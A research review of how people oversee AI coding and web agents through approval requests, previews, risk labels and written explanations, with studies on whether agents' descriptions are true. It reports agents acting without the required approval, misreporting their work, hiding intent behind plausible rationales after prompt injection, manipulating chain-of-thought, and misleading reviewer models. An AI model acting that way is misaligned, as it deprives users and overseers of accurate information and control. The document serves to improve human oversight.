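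Kumar and colleagues observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on 33 open problems in projects they knew. The developers read the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code and the agent's explanation after 31%. They also watched the agent work live for 84% of their prompts, and for 23% of prompts this was their only check. Most were new to Cursor, a researcher was watching, and the researchers chose the tool in early 2025, so the exact figures may not describe practice today. Still, the developers clearly preferred diffs to explanations, and the three who had used Cursor before read even fewer explanations.

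The agent ran commands in response to 10% of the prompts that didn't request any. Cursor lets a developer reject an edit after reading the diff, but a command may have done something permanent before anyone reads about it.

Wu and colleagues similarly found that careful code reviewers were not significantly more careful than other developers about approving actions. Their survey was too small to rule out a moderate difference (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.41 to 1.42). The share of all respondents who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of these approvals may have been sensible if the actions were routine, which Wu and colleagues did not ask about.

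One explanation is that developers check what they can see, and they have a diff for code but nothing comparable for most other actions. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. Developers who said they inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But reading a file produces no diff, so diffs can't be the whole reason these developers were more careful about it. They may simply like to look at details.

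Meta has stronger evidence that a display can change what reviewers feel responsible for. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment in which the company showed reviewers AI-written fixes inside the diff. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at the changes, and engineers said they felt obliged to check the fixes before accepting. Meta then collapsed the fixes so reviewers could concentrate on the original code.

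The other explanation is that developers think of code as the thing that needs review. In the second part of Braz and colleagues' experiment, the researchers told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look at the same diff again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the range check. One participant explained that they had looked for correct code the first time and for security flaws the second time. A second look might have helped even without the warning, but nobody found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted when they looked again, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the warning.

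So knowing what type of flaw to look for matters a great deal. General awareness of danger doesn't seem to have the same effect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This adjustment was needed because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests.

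For code, what developers think to look for probably explains more of the misses than the diff format does. For actions, the format must matter too, because a request to run `make clean` doesn't show what the command will delete, even to a developer determined to check. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that previews of an action's effects would lead to closer review and better decisions, but they don't test this. An experiment could separate the effect of previews from the effect of knowing what to look for by varying both the preview and the instructions. Some people would see only the command but be told to look for unwanted deletions, while others would see the preview without that warning.

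## Structured previews

A diff compares an old version with a new one, so it is mainly useful for file edits. For most other actions, an approval request can use a structured preview with labelled fields. Ordinary software fills in these fields from the same values that the tool will receive, so the preview of an email shows the address it will be sent to, even if the agent picked the wrong recipient.

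A language model can also write the text in these boxes. The result may look identical, but nothing guarantees that the text under "To" matches the address in the tool call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) calls this a narrated card and contrasts it with trusted rendering, in which trusted code computes everything on the card from the action itself, apart from one box labelled as the agent's untrusted explanation. Trusted rendering also requires different actions to produce different cards, so a card that listed only the first of an email's recipients would fail even if everything on it were true. Language models standing in for approvers caught far more attacks with trusted cards than with narrated ones, but the study had no human participants.

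A preview designed for one type of action can still differ from what the agent does. *AgentClick* (2026) replaces terminal text with browser pages designed for reviewing emails, plans or code. The agent submits a proposal to a review server, waits for the person's answer and then acts. The page shows what the agent submitted, so an email preview is accurate only if the agent then sends the same email.

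### An email, a payment and a deletion

These invented examples compare what a tool call might contain with what a good preview would show.

| Action | Field | In the tool call | In the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Recipients | `board@example.com` | Board mailing list: 14 people, 3 outside the company |
| Email | Attachment | `/home/ana/q3.pdf` | `q3.pdf`, 2.1 MB, with a link to open it |
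| Email | Body | The new text and a quoted thread | Both, in full |
| Payment | Payee | "Acme Ltd" and an account number | The account number and the name the bank holds for it |
| Payment | Amount | `125000`, `EUR` | €1,250.00 |
| Payment | Account | `acct_02` | Company account ending in 4471 |
| Deletion | Target | `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` | Everything in `/home/ana/app/build` except hidden files |
| Deletion | Number of files | Nothing | 1,204 |
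| Deletion | Can they be restored? | Nothing | No: `rm` bypasses the Trash, and Git has no copy |

For emails, the recipients field matters most. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent sends it but also blind-copies an outside address, which it leaves out of its otherwise accurate description. A preview generated from the tool call would list both addresses. It should show addresses, not only names, because names are easy to fake. The same paper describes an incident on the chat service Discord in which a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and the agent gave them administrative access. The preview should also link to the exact file attached, because a filename doesn't prove what the file contains. The body should include any quoted thread, which may contain remarks the user wouldn't want a new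 recipient to read.

European payment rules offer a legal model for this kind of display. They require the code that authorizes a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. But an approver who sees only these two details could still pay the right supplier from the wrong account, or approve a payment without noticing that it repeats every month. The preview also has to convert units, since a payment service that takes amounts in cents will receive 125000 for a bill of €1,250.

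The deletion requires the most work from the software, which has to read the variable in the agent's own shell and follow symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approval dialogs that showed one location when the link led to another. A trial run can count the files, and an approver who expects about a thousand build files would probably stop on seeing 80,000. Whether the files can be restored depends on things outside the command, such as what Git has recorded and whether a backup exists.

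Structured previews work best for tools with specific arguments. A general shell tool has only one important argument, the command, so its preview may be little more than the raw text with a label. For `npm run clean`, the fields might read "Program: npm" and "Script: clean", which doesn't show what the script would delete. Developers could avoid some of these unclear previews by giving the agent a separate deletion tool that accepts only a full path.

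### Clicks on a web page

Some agents operate websites with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. An example in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* represents a click as `left_click` with the coordinates `[512, 742]`. A preview could show these values accurately and still be useless, because the approver can't tell from them whether the click would land on "Cancel" or "Place order".

Other companies' formats don't solve this. Google's Gemini 3 models write an "intent" for the actions they propose, so the readable part of the request is text that software hasn't checked. In sample code from OpenAI, the model writes a program that uses screenshot coordinates, and the instructions tell it to check the screen after a short group of actions. An approver who is asked about the whole group may have to judge a click on a page that hasn't loaded yet.

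A screenshot with a ring around the target shows which button the agent is about to press and nearby details such as the price. But the website controls the button's label and what happens after the click. The page may also change while the request is waiting, and important settings may be off-screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was told to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question led it to tick a box agreeing to personalized advertising. If an approver had then seen a screenshot with a ring around "Subscribe", the ring could have drawn their eye away from the box. When the browser exposes the form's contents, the preview could add a field such as "Personalized advertising: yes".

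Tang and colleagues also tested how well people oversee a web agent on manipulative pages. Their 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. Each page contained one manipulative design, such as a harmful setting switched on by default. The study counted letting the video play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

On 10 of the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper reports 14 improvements because it includes the ties.) The share who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, while the share who avoided unnecessary account registration fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the figures for individual designs are uncertain.

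The overall improvement doesn't show that participants had become better at spotting manipulation. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Every page in the experiment was manipulative, so the improvement could reflect either better judgment or a greater readiness to refuse. Some of the gain may also come from the agent itself, Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it had resisted manipulation best in their earlier tests.

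Several participants looked only at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result. A marked screenshot would show the proposed action and the page together, but it might also lead people to look only at what is marked.

### How an accurate preview can mislead

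A preview can leave out the most important field even if every field it shows is correct. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), an Amazon Web Services guideline last updated in September 2026, includes a sample card for releasing new software. The card shows the service, version and stage, and that the user can return to the current version for 24 hours. Those fields are useful, but the card might look the same for a release that also altered customer records.

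Cloudscape Design System puts a tool call's arguments in an optional section that the user has to expand. This keeps the request short and does little harm in the guideline's example, where the agent only lists proposed code changes. For an email tool, the same layout would hide the recipient's address unless the approver expanded the section.

Even when a preview includes a field, truncation can hide the dangerous part. If a narrow box cuts off the end of a path, the approver may not be able to tell whether it leads to the build folder or the source code. Truncation can also hide a deletion at the end of a long command. Cloudscape's advice to show long commands in full is sound, though it won't make people read them. If software must shorten a field, it should show how much it has left out.

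An unresolved variable may be more misleading in a preview than in the raw command. "Target: `$BUILD_DIR/*`" looks like the result of a lookup, even though no lookup took place. If the software can't find the variable's value, "Target: unknown until the command runs" would be more accurate and would give the approver a reason to refuse.

Cloudscape's card for `npm test` includes a sentence under the command saying that the tests modify no files and publish nothing. An approver can't confirm this from the command alone, since `npm test` is another case of indirection. The guideline doesn't specify whether the agent, the tool's maker or other software should write that sentence, so an approver could easily mistake an unchecked description for a computed field.

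The action can also change after the person approves it. Kodathala and colleagues found that this was possible in four of the eight agent frameworks where they could measure it. Their own system stores the approved call and executes only that.

### Risk labels supplied by the tool

A preview might also include a field for risk, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's maker supply labels of this kind, called annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) described the four that concern behaviour in a blog post in March:

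| Annotation | What "true" means | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside systems or people | True |

The assumed values are cautious, but a malicious tool can supply reassuring ones, for example by labeling itself read-only and then deleting the user's files. During the original discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a label that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call the annotations hints and let each application decide how much weight to give them. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come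 from a trusted source. It also recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call.

According to the March post, no application displayed the annotations in approval requests. Applications most often used them to decide whether to ask for approval at all, so a false "read-only" label could prevent a request from appearing.

Even an accurate annotation describes the tool, not the particular call. A file-deletion tool has the same label whether it deletes one temporary file or a home folder. The risk also depends on the agent's other tools. Searching email is fairly safe until the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send messages, because instructions hidden in a page could make it leak the emails it finds. A Model Context Protocol working group is considering six proposals to change the annotations, as well as whether some labels should be set when a tool runs.

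Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without requesting approval. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft without approval is much less serious than sending an email without it, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure it.

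They also found that a request can be wrong about how long a permission lasts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked to delete files in a folder and indicated that the permission would end when the user began a new task. But the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened it. Fixed text written by a developer can be false too, so a preview needs testing against what the software does.

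Researchers and companies seem to disagree about how often agents should ask for approval. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined used approval requests, but only three of the 21 research systems in their survey relied on the user to judge actions as they arose. Michael and Roesner worry that frequent requests will lead people to grant too much permission, and that the usual alternative, an automated reviewer, gives users little control. None of the 21 systems combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI.

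### Whether organized information improves decisions

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of adding exact arguments to an approval request. Other evidence about organized displays comes from neighbouring tasks.

In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced researchers and developers to review summaries of proposed code changes. Each person reviewed the same two cases in three text formats. One grouped the facts by source, such as the original request or the test results. Another arranged the same facts in a ledger with links between related records, and the third added an index of connections to the ledger. Participants had to identify the relevant constraint, judge the evidence, choose what to do and say who had the authority to decide.

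Participants answered 18 of 20 correctly with the source fragments, 20 of 20 with the ledger and 20 of 20 with the index. Both errors came from one person, who marked the evidence "adequate" because it was enough to reject the proposal, while the researchers meant adequate for approval. Scoring that person's reasoning instead of the label would raise the source fragments score to 20 of 20.

The scores were so close to the maximum that the comparison could hardly have detected a benefit. The participants had also answered both cases correctly in an earlier pilot. Nobody approved a bad proposal in any format. The comparison included no good proposals, so it could not measure needless refusals.

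*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, which left more room for improvement. Twelve people checked answers that a web agent had already produced. One interface showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other also marked up the screenshots and listed the task's requirements, each linked to the relevant evidence. Overall accuracy was 73% with the simpler interface and 77% with the other, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

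When participants did catch an error, they took about 230 seconds on average with the richer interface, compared with 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the richer interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. They had prepared these marks by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so when that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the screen showed a check mark. In that respect the display was closer to a narrated card than to a structured preview.

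## Natural-language explanations and whether they are true

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, green check marks made an agent's claims look like verified facts. A natural-language explanation in an approval request can have the same effect. It is easier to read than a shell command, and may be the only useful part of the request for an approver who can't read one. But ordinary software can't copy the explanation from the action's arguments, as it can an email address, so nothing guarantees that the explanation is true.

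### Describing, justifying and reassuring

A sentence about a proposed action can describe it, justify it or assure the reader that it is safe. Here is one of each for the disk-space example, `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What the approver would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Empties the build folder." | The command and the value of `BUILD_DIR` |
| Rationale | "The new build needs 4 GB and the disk has 1 GB free." | The free space and the size of a build |
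| Assurance | "This is safe because the next build will recreate the files." | Everything in the folder, and whether anyone needs it |

These checks are independent. The disk may be full while the variable is empty, so a true rationale is not evidence that the description beside it is accurate. The assurance is the hardest to check, because "safe" depends on what the folder contains and what the user cares about, and the command includes neither. Cloudscape's sample card includes this kind of assurance under `npm test`, stating that the tests modify no files and publish nothing.

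A single explanation often describes an action, gives a reason for it and calls it safe, as in "Safely clearing old build files to free up space, as you asked." The words "as you asked" also imply that the user authorized the deletion, when the user asked only for more space. An approver who remembers that request may believe the whole sentence.

### Who writes the sentence

The explanation can come from the agent that proposes the action, a second model, or a developer who writes fixed text in advance. One request may combine text from several of these sources. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a sample request with "Run the test suite" above the command `npm test` and "This command requires approval" below it. The lower line is fixed text, and the model probably wrote the upper one, since Claude's shell calls usually include a short description.

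If an agent describes a command as "Run the test suite" without having opened the project's `package.json` file, it is guessing from the script's name, even though the description sounds like a report of what the command does.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives the model standing instructions about when to ask for permission, placed before the user's first message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). One version of those instructions, in a code change by daniel-oai (2026, *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures*), tells the model to write a short question to the user in a field called `justification`, such as "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?"

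The same instructions tell the model to ask before taking a potentially destructive action, such as `rm`, that the user did not explicitly request. An agent following them might ask, "Do you want to delete the old build files to free up space?" A question can't be false, but this one assumes that the command deletes old build files. If the variable is empty, a user who says yes has approved deleting their home folder.

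That question may also be the only explanation the user gets. Codex normally runs commands in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and when a command fails because of the sandbox, the model's instructions are to request approval without messaging the user first.

Codex's field names don't reliably show whether a text describes an action or gives a reason for it, or who wrote the text. OpenAI's *Hooks*, a guide for developers who attach their own scripts to Codex, defines the field `description` as the "human-readable approval reason, when Codex has one". In OpenAI's *Rules*, `justification` is text that a person writes once, when creating a rule about certain commands. The example, about pull requests, is "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval". Codex may show this text in approval requests, so unless the screen shows who wrote it, a user can't tell whether the model wrote it for this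 command or an administrator wrote it months ago.

A request can also arrive with no explanation. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide to building other interfaces for Codex, lists the `reason` field as optional. Requests for network access include the host and protocol, and the guide advises developers to build a network-specific prompt. Software could insert those values into a fixed sentence, such as "Allow a connection to example.com over HTTPS?", and the result would be as accurate as a structured preview.

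Nothing the agent reads can change fixed text, but the developer writes that text before knowing which command it will accompany. It can therefore usually explain why the software stopped, but not what is unusual about the particular action.

### What Cursor's users have asked for

Some users find fixed text unhelpful. The Cursor forum post *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations* objected to the line "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50", which appeared when the agent wanted to check how busy a server was, and suggested "Checking server load as you requested" instead. A reply explained that the line gave the reason for asking permission, not the reason for running the command, and that a description was probably already at the top of the tool call.

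The line was hard to read, but it correctly stated that the command was not on the list of those allowed to run without approval. The suggested replacement is friendlier, but the agent would write it, and "as you requested" would tell users that they had authorized the command, which is one of the things they need to decide. The same user wanted `php artisan migrate` described as "Migrating database tables into MySQL", but the command runs migration files stored in the project, and one of them might delete a column of data.

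*Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)* proposed a button that would give much more detail, explaining each program and option in the command, the order in which they run, how the command relates to the task, and what success or failure would look like. A reply confirmed that the approval card showed only why the agent had paused, and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat in the meantime. The posts show that some people want explanations, but not that explanations would improve their decisions.

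### Four faults in an explanation

An agent could describe a command as "Deletes old build files" when the command's `BUILD_DIR` variable is empty. The description would be false, but not necessarily meant to deceive. The variable's name suggests a build folder, and the model may have just paraphrased it. Comparing the description with the command wouldn't expose the error, because the command contains the same misleading name. The approver would have to look up the variable's value.

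Suppose the variable holds `/home/ana/app/build`, and that this folder contains last week's build, today's build and the only copy of last month's release. "Deletes everything in `/home/ana/app/build`" is true, but it doesn't mention the release. An omission like this is hard to catch because the sentence contains no error to notice, so the approver has to think to ask what is in the folder. An explanation can't include everything, but it should include any fact that could change the decision, as this one could.

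"Deletes last week's build" is too narrow a description, because the command also deletes everything else in the folder except hidden files. Someone who reads shell commands could catch the error from the command alone, since nothing in `/*` selects files by date. Other readers would come away with a precise but wrong idea of what will be deleted.

The hardest fault to detect automatically is a true sentence that misleads. "Git doesn't track the build folder, so this won't change the project's recorded history" is true and sounds reassuring, but it omits that Git therefore has no copy from which to restore the release. The same fact could have introduced a warning, such as "Git doesn't track the build folder, so you can't get these files back from it." A program that checked each statement for truth would pass both versions.

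### How often agents' descriptions match their code

The closest large measurements come from pull requests, where researchers can compare an agent's description with the code it submitted. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found a clear mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

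Those figures come from an automatic score that doesn't examine what the code does. Of the score, 40% depends on whether the description matches the types of files changed. If it mentions tests, for instance, the pull request should change test files. Another 30% depends on whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, and the last 30% on whether its wording suits the type of task. A description could score well even if it said the edit switched a setting on when the edit switched it off.

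Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. The score identified only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were clear mismatches. The 600 were not a simple random sample, so these percentages can't be used directly to calculate a corrected rate, but the true rate is probably above 1.7%. The count also excludes descriptions that only partly matched the code.

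The researchers classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% had generic or unfinished text. The first three of the four faults in the disk-space example have rough counterparts here. The fourth, a true sentence that misleads, would match the code, so this method would probably miss it.

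Claimed but missing changes made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches. Many such changes may come from abandoned work, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A plan the agent never carried out is less worrying than a false account of finished work.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of that gap, because it produced more than half of the mismatches and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents combined, acceptance rates calculated from the published figures were about 62% with a mismatch and 82% without one. Maintainers may have noticed the mismatches and decided the code was good anyway. Someone approving a shell command is less able to do that, because they can't inspect the result first.

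Other measurements look more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to score how close each description was in meaning to its diff. With one model, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 and people's 0.93; with another, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78. These scores show that agents write about the right subject, but they are much weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, since "deletes the build folder" and "deletes everything except the build folder" are about the same subject.

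*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits, the separate recorded steps of a change, better than people did, while people were better at summarizing whole pull requests. This is mildly encouraging because an approval request usually concerns a single step. But the study scored commit messages by their similarity to messages another model had generated from the code, so it too did not measure whether the descriptions were true.

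A commit message also describes an edit that already exists, while the sentence in an approval request is a prediction about a command that hasn't run. Whether the prediction is true may depend on the state of a particular computer, so an agent that is excellent at summarizing edits could still be wrong about `BUILD_DIR`.

Users' complaints show that agents sometimes misreport their work, but not how often. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure, and their categories include agents misrepresenting the actions they had taken. The researchers don't treat these counts as a measure of prevalence. People can only post about failures they have noticed, which is a serious limitation because 73 experienced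 users in the same research judged the more severe types of failure harder to notice.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A rationale can contain two claims. When an agent writes, "I'm deleting these files because the new build needs 4 GB," the approver can check how much space the build needs, but nobody can tell from the disk whether that need led the model to propose the deletion. The model generates both the command and the rationale, and nothing in that process ensures that the rationale states what led to the command.

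Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. The newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model can intentionally manipulate its chain of thought, and that the company considers this a reason to trust the text less when looking for misalignment. A short justification addressed to the user deserves no more trust, since the model writes it to obtain approval.

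The model's real reason for deleting the build folder may not matter much, since the release is gone either way. The reason matters more when an outsider has influenced the agent. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to upload the project's passwords, and the agent describes the upload as "Sends diagnostic data to find out why the build fails". This rationale fits the user's task and doesn't mention the web page, so the approver would learn more from the destination address. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a model strategically hiding its intent may still produce a request that looks benign.

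### A second model as the author

Trębacz and colleagues describe a mode of Codex in which a second model answers approval requests in place of the user. They argue for separating the roles of acting and approving because developers optimize the main agent to complete tasks, which pushes it to treat approval requests as obstacles. The second model only has to decide whether the action should run.

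The same argument supports having a second model write the explanations people read. A model that doesn't have to finish the build is under less pressure to leave out the release in the build folder. Pressure is only one cause of bad explanations, though, and the second model can't mention the release if neither model has checked what is in the folder.

The second model's input therefore matters a great deal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks but rarely does. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* describes a change that keeps the agent's `justification` in the data about the proposed action, so the reviewer can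 also read the agent's argument for approval.

Suppose the project's instructions wrongly state that `BUILD_DIR` always points to the build folder. An agent that reads them could write a false description by mistake, and a second model that finds the same claim in the transcript could easily repeat it. Anthropic's reviewer avoids part of this problem because it reads none of the agent's prose, but it still reads the command, which contains the misleading name. Looking up the variable in the agent's own shell would be a better check than asking a second model that relies on the same text.

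The results for Codex's reviewer are good but don't rule out such errors. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, it refused the proposed action in 90.3% of synthetic cases where an overeager agent proposed something harmful, such as an irreversible operation. They also found that testers could mislead it into approving some commands. The tests measured the reviewer's decisions, not whether the rationales it gave were true, and a model can correctly refuse a command for the wrong reason. The rationale for a refusal goes back to the main agent, so the tests also provide little evidence of how well the reviewer would explain a command to a person.

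The separate chat suggested on Cursor's forum gives a second model even less to read. If the user pasted in only the command, the false project instructions couldn't mislead that model. It could warn that the command would target everything under the root directory if `BUILD_DIR` were empty, which the agent's sentence didn't mention. But it couldn't tell whether the variable was empty, what the folder contained, or whether the user had asked for the deletion.

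An approval request could show the agent's explanation beside one from a second model. If the two disagreed, the approver would have good reason to stop and investigate. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears, because both models might be repeating the same false line in the project's instructions.

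## What people understand when they cannot read the code

A developer who doubts an agent's explanation can compare it with the command. Many people who answer approval requests can't, because they have never learned to program. They may still use agents that write code in the background. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) surveyed 26 marketing and sales professionals without programming experience. Eighteen said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data at least weekly.

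Users who can't read code can't check a plain-language translation against it, so showing them both the code and the translation doesn't help much. The names of an agent's tools are little help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that users have to judge consequences such as spending and deletion from technical names that don't express those consequences.

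There is little evidence about how people without shell experience judge shell commands. *ShellVis* (2026), for example, tested a live display for shell scripts only with people who had used the shell for at least a year. Database queries are the best-studied parallel. A person types a question in everyday language, software translates it into SQL (the language most databases use), and the person has to decide whether the SQL matches what they meant.

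### One query in four forms

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) asked people how many authors in a database of books were named Adam. Four of the ten people who used an AI tool submitted a query with the condition in the last line below. The rest of the query is simplified here.

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM author
WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%';
```

The sign `%` stands for any run of characters, including none, so the pattern matches every name that contains "Adam", such as Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. The query returned 39, but the correct answer was 21. Nothing on the screen indicated a problem, since the query ran without an error and 39 is a believable number.

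The table shows how the query might look in different displays. The two Adams in the last row are invented.

| Form | What the person reads | Is the error visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `LIKE '%Adam%'` | Only to someone who knows what `%` means |
| One-sentence paraphrase | Counts the authors named Adam. | No |
| Step-by-step explanation | 1. Take the list of authors. 2. Keep those whose name contains "Adam". 3. Count them. | Yes, if the reader thinks of the surname Adams |
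| Intermediate results | After step 2: Adam Novak, Adam Reyes, Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams, Douglas Adams | Yes |

The paraphrase hides the error because it repeats the user's question instead of describing the query. A single sentence, such as "Counts the authors whose name contains 'Adam'," could have exposed it. The explanation needs to keep the exact condition, and dividing the text into steps makes the condition harder to leave out.

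The intermediate results are the easiest to check, because the reader only has to recognize that Douglas Adams isn't called Adam. But a sample can miss an error. Of the 39 authors the query counted, 18 were wrong, so five chosen at random would include at least one wrong name about 96% of the time. If only one of the 39 were wrong, a sample of five would include it just 13% of the time. The list also leaves out anyone the query missed. If the database stored one Adam's name in capitals and the pattern didn't match it, the count would be too low even if every name on the list were correct.

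In a command that deletes records, the same condition would delete 18 authors by mistake.

### Business users who saw only explanations

The participants' situation in Virk and Liu's experiment is close to that of an approver who can't program. Virk and Liu asked ten marketing and sales professionals to judge an AI's answers to eight questions about a television company's sales. The AI had written and run code, but participants saw only an explanation of its method and results. Virk and Liu edited the explanations to match the code, so if participants missed a flaw, an inaccurate explanation wasn't the reason.

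Participants also had good reason to be careful. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who performed best earned a bonus worth 75% of their base pay.

Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI looked for the mix of prices and advertising that would bring the most sales but never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody questioned this, although doing so required no technical training. Most also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, whose effect on sales is basic marketing knowledge.

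Participants noticed explicit errors more often than missing elements, so they might also overlook an omission like the unmentioned release in the build folder.

Some participants asked for charts or other concrete data. A chief marketing officer complained that without them, "we're just supposed to trust the results". *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an earlier study of 22 data analysts, where those comfortable with code read it, while others preferred explanations or went back to the original data.

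In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 similar professionals explanations divided into labelled steps. Half the explanations also listed two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions. The steps clearly helped with only one flaw, which was that the AI had tested only $1,000 when asked about prices between $800 and $1,200.

| Explanation | Participants who noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
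|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Steps | 8 of 9 |
| Steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Groups this small could differ that much by chance. The technical alternatives may also have distracted people on this task, because the flaw was simple. On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have made people think harder in general.

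The experiment can't show how often these professionals would reject a sound analysis, since every task had at least one flaw. Some of their criticisms were mistaken. One participant thought an AI should use more data to test its model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

### What a faithful translation can expose

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a system that translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. They worry that a language model's summary could leave out the very detail that makes the code differ from what the user wanted, as the paraphrase of the Adam query does.

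To find out how much a faithful English translation of code could reveal, researchers collected bugs from code that two language models had written. Two experienced programmers judged that 156 of one model's 191 bugs (82%) and 169 of the other's 203 (83%) were recognizable from the English alone. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough.

These figures are better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. The programmers could see the code, the tests and the error messages, and they already knew that each program was faulty. A user who sees only the English would first have to suspect a problem.

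The remaining bugs involved details such as the choice of library function, the meaning of its arguments, and side effects, which are changes a program makes beyond returning a result. These details may matter more in approval requests than in the data-processing tasks that Yuan and colleagues studied, because an action that needs approval is usually meant to change something.

The largest group of visible bugs arose because the user's request had left something open and the model had made a plausible choice. A non-programmer may be the best person to make that choice, if the display presents it as a question. Yuan and colleagues' system does this by having a language model pick out suspicious lines and write questions about them. In a test with eight people, half of them with little programming experience, it produced more correct programs than the simpler methods for most of the time spent.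 But participants received the translation and the questions together, so the test doesn't show that they would have found the errors from the translation alone. With one model, the system averaged about nine questions per ordinary programming task and 86 per finance task, far too many for an approval request.

### Experiments with explained queries

Database researchers had earlier tried to help people check code they couldn't read. In 2021, Narechania and colleagues presented DIY, a system that splits a query into steps and shows each step's result on a small sample of data. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's summary, participants checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the sample, but some struggled with explanations of joins, the operations that combine tables.

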